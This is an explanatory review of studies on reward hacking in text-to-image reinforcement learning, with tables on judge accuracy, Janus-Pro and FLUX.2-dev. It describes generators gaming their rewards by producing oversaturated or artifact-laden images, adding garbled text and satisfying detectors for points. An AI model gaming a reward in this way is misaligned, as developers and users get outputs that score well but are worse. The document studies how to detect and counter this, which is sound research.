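In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the generator Janus-Pro with several rewards, including HPSv2, an object detector, and a VLM trained to check whether an image matches its prompt. They also tracked other measures during training. Training on each reward raised that reward's score and usually the scores of similar measures, while unrelated measures often fell. HPSv2 led to bright, oversaturated images that followed the prompt less well.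 The object detector and the VLM led to simple, object-centered scenes that looked worse. Combining HPSv2 with the object detector gave more balanced results but didn't remove the problem.

All of these rewards also led to structural artifacts, such as distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why the rewards didn't prevent this, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images in which only one had such artifacts. The accuracies below give half credit for ties.

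| Judge | Clean image scored higher | Tie | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 53% |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 58% |
| Prompt-matching VLM | 39 | 149 | 56% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 80% |

HPSv2 matches 83.3% of the labels in its own test set but is barely better than chance on these pairs. Its scores do not penalize a generator for producing artifacts, and artifacts do not affect the object detector's results as long as it can still recognize the objects.

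Hong and colleagues' remedy, ArtifactReward, scores an image by the probability that a seven-billion-parameter VLM answers "no" when asked whether the image has unrealistic artifacts. They improved the wording of the question with an automatic search that used about 200 labeled images. The 80% accuracy may be an overestimate if those images resemble the test pairs.

The damage from a reward also depends on the generator. Hong and colleagues trained a small and a large version of Janus-Pro and had GPT-4o grade the images they generated from WISE's world-knowledge prompts.

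| Generator and reward | Match to the prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, untrained | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| With HPSv2 | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| With HPSv2 and ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 |
| 7 billion parameters, untrained | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| With HPSv2 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| With HPSv2 and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |

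HPSv2 improved the small generator on all three measures. It made the large generator's images prettier but less realistic and slightly less faithful to the prompt. A reward model that improves a weak generator can therefore harm a stronger one. Developers usually face this risk when they apply an older reward model to a newer generator.

ArtifactReward restored the lost realism, with some loss of aesthetic quality. However, GPT-4o may not judge that improvement reliably. Its accuracy was close to chance when Parthasarathy and colleagues asked it to spot impossible human poses, and many of the artifacts here are anatomical, so human ratings would be more convincing.

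### Combining rewards

Ban and colleagues trained a much stronger generator, FLUX.2-dev, with different combinations of rewards. For each of 1,000 prompts, a VLM compared the trained generator's image with the original generator's, seeing the pair in both orders. The preference reward is the one they trained on Arena votes. The faithfulness reward is the share of a prompt's checklist questions, about 18 on average, that another VLM answers with "yes". The table shows the trained generator's win rate, where 50% means no improvement.

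| Reward used in training | Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge | GPT-5.4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness only | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Preference only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Both | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| Both, plus a check for unrequested additions | 60.5% | 55.6% |
| The same, with the check only on strict prompts | 64.2% | 56.2% |
| Final version | 66.0% | 57.2% |

Training on faithfulness alone made the generator worse, even though users want faithful images. The images lost detail, and sometimes the requested style and scenery. Training on preference alone brought no improvement with one judge and a clear loss with the other. Combining the two rewards worked better than using either alone, probably because the preference reward gives low scores to washed-out images that can pass the faithfulness checklist, and the checklist gives low scores to attractive images that leave out half the prompt.

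Adding more rewards isn't always better. A published recipe that combines PickScore, HPSv2, CLIPScore and two narrower rewards won only 29.0% of comparisons with Gemini as the judge. How the rewards are combined also matters. Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures and found that the generator had learned to add garbled text and to turn illustrations into photographs. They built detectors for both tricks. Adding the detectors' verdicts to the reward gave a win rate of 52.6%, because the generator could earn points just by satisfying the detectors. The win rate was 63.5% when a detected trick instead canceled any positive preference reward for that image, which meant the generator earned nothing extra for satisfying the detectors.

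The final version averages the parameter changes from two training runs, one with the detectors and one without. One run clearly lost to the original generator on 204 prompts and the other on 234, but both lost on only 92 of the same prompts.

Training the preference reward on more data also helped. Versions trained on about 10,000, 100,000 and 500,000 votes had win rates of 53.7%, 60.7% and 61.1%, and the version trained on the full set of over five million had 64.2%. The difference between 60.7% and 61.1% is well within the margin of error.

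As with Janus-Pro, the same reward had different effects on different generators. Training on the Arena preference reward left FLUX.2-dev about even with its original version but lowered Ideogram 4, another strong generator, to a 26.6% win rate, despite an extra reward for rendering text correctly. The reward model, and therefore its accuracy on held-out votes, was the same in both cases.

### Checking the win rates against people

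The win rates after training also come from judges, so they have the same weaknesses as other automatic verdicts. Ban and colleagues tested five checkpoints from each run and reported the one that did best with Gemini as the judge on the same 1,000 prompts. This raises the Gemini win rates slightly, since the best of five noisy results tends to be a lucky one. Which preference reward is better also depends on the judge. When Ban and colleagues trained on PickScore alone instead of the Arena reward, the win rate fell from 50.7% to 46.1% with Gemini as the judge but rose from 41.7% to 51.7% with GPT-5.4.

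In human votes on the Arena leaderboard, the final version leads the original FLUX.2-dev by 69 points. That lead implies that people would prefer the final version about 60% of the time, or between 57% and 62% if the leaderboard's margins are 95% intervals. Gemini's 66.0% is above that range, and GPT-5.4's 57.2% is at its lower end. Both judges correctly rated the trained generator as better, but Gemini overstated the improvement. The human vote is also a favorable test for this reward model, because the voters come from the same website that supplied its training data.
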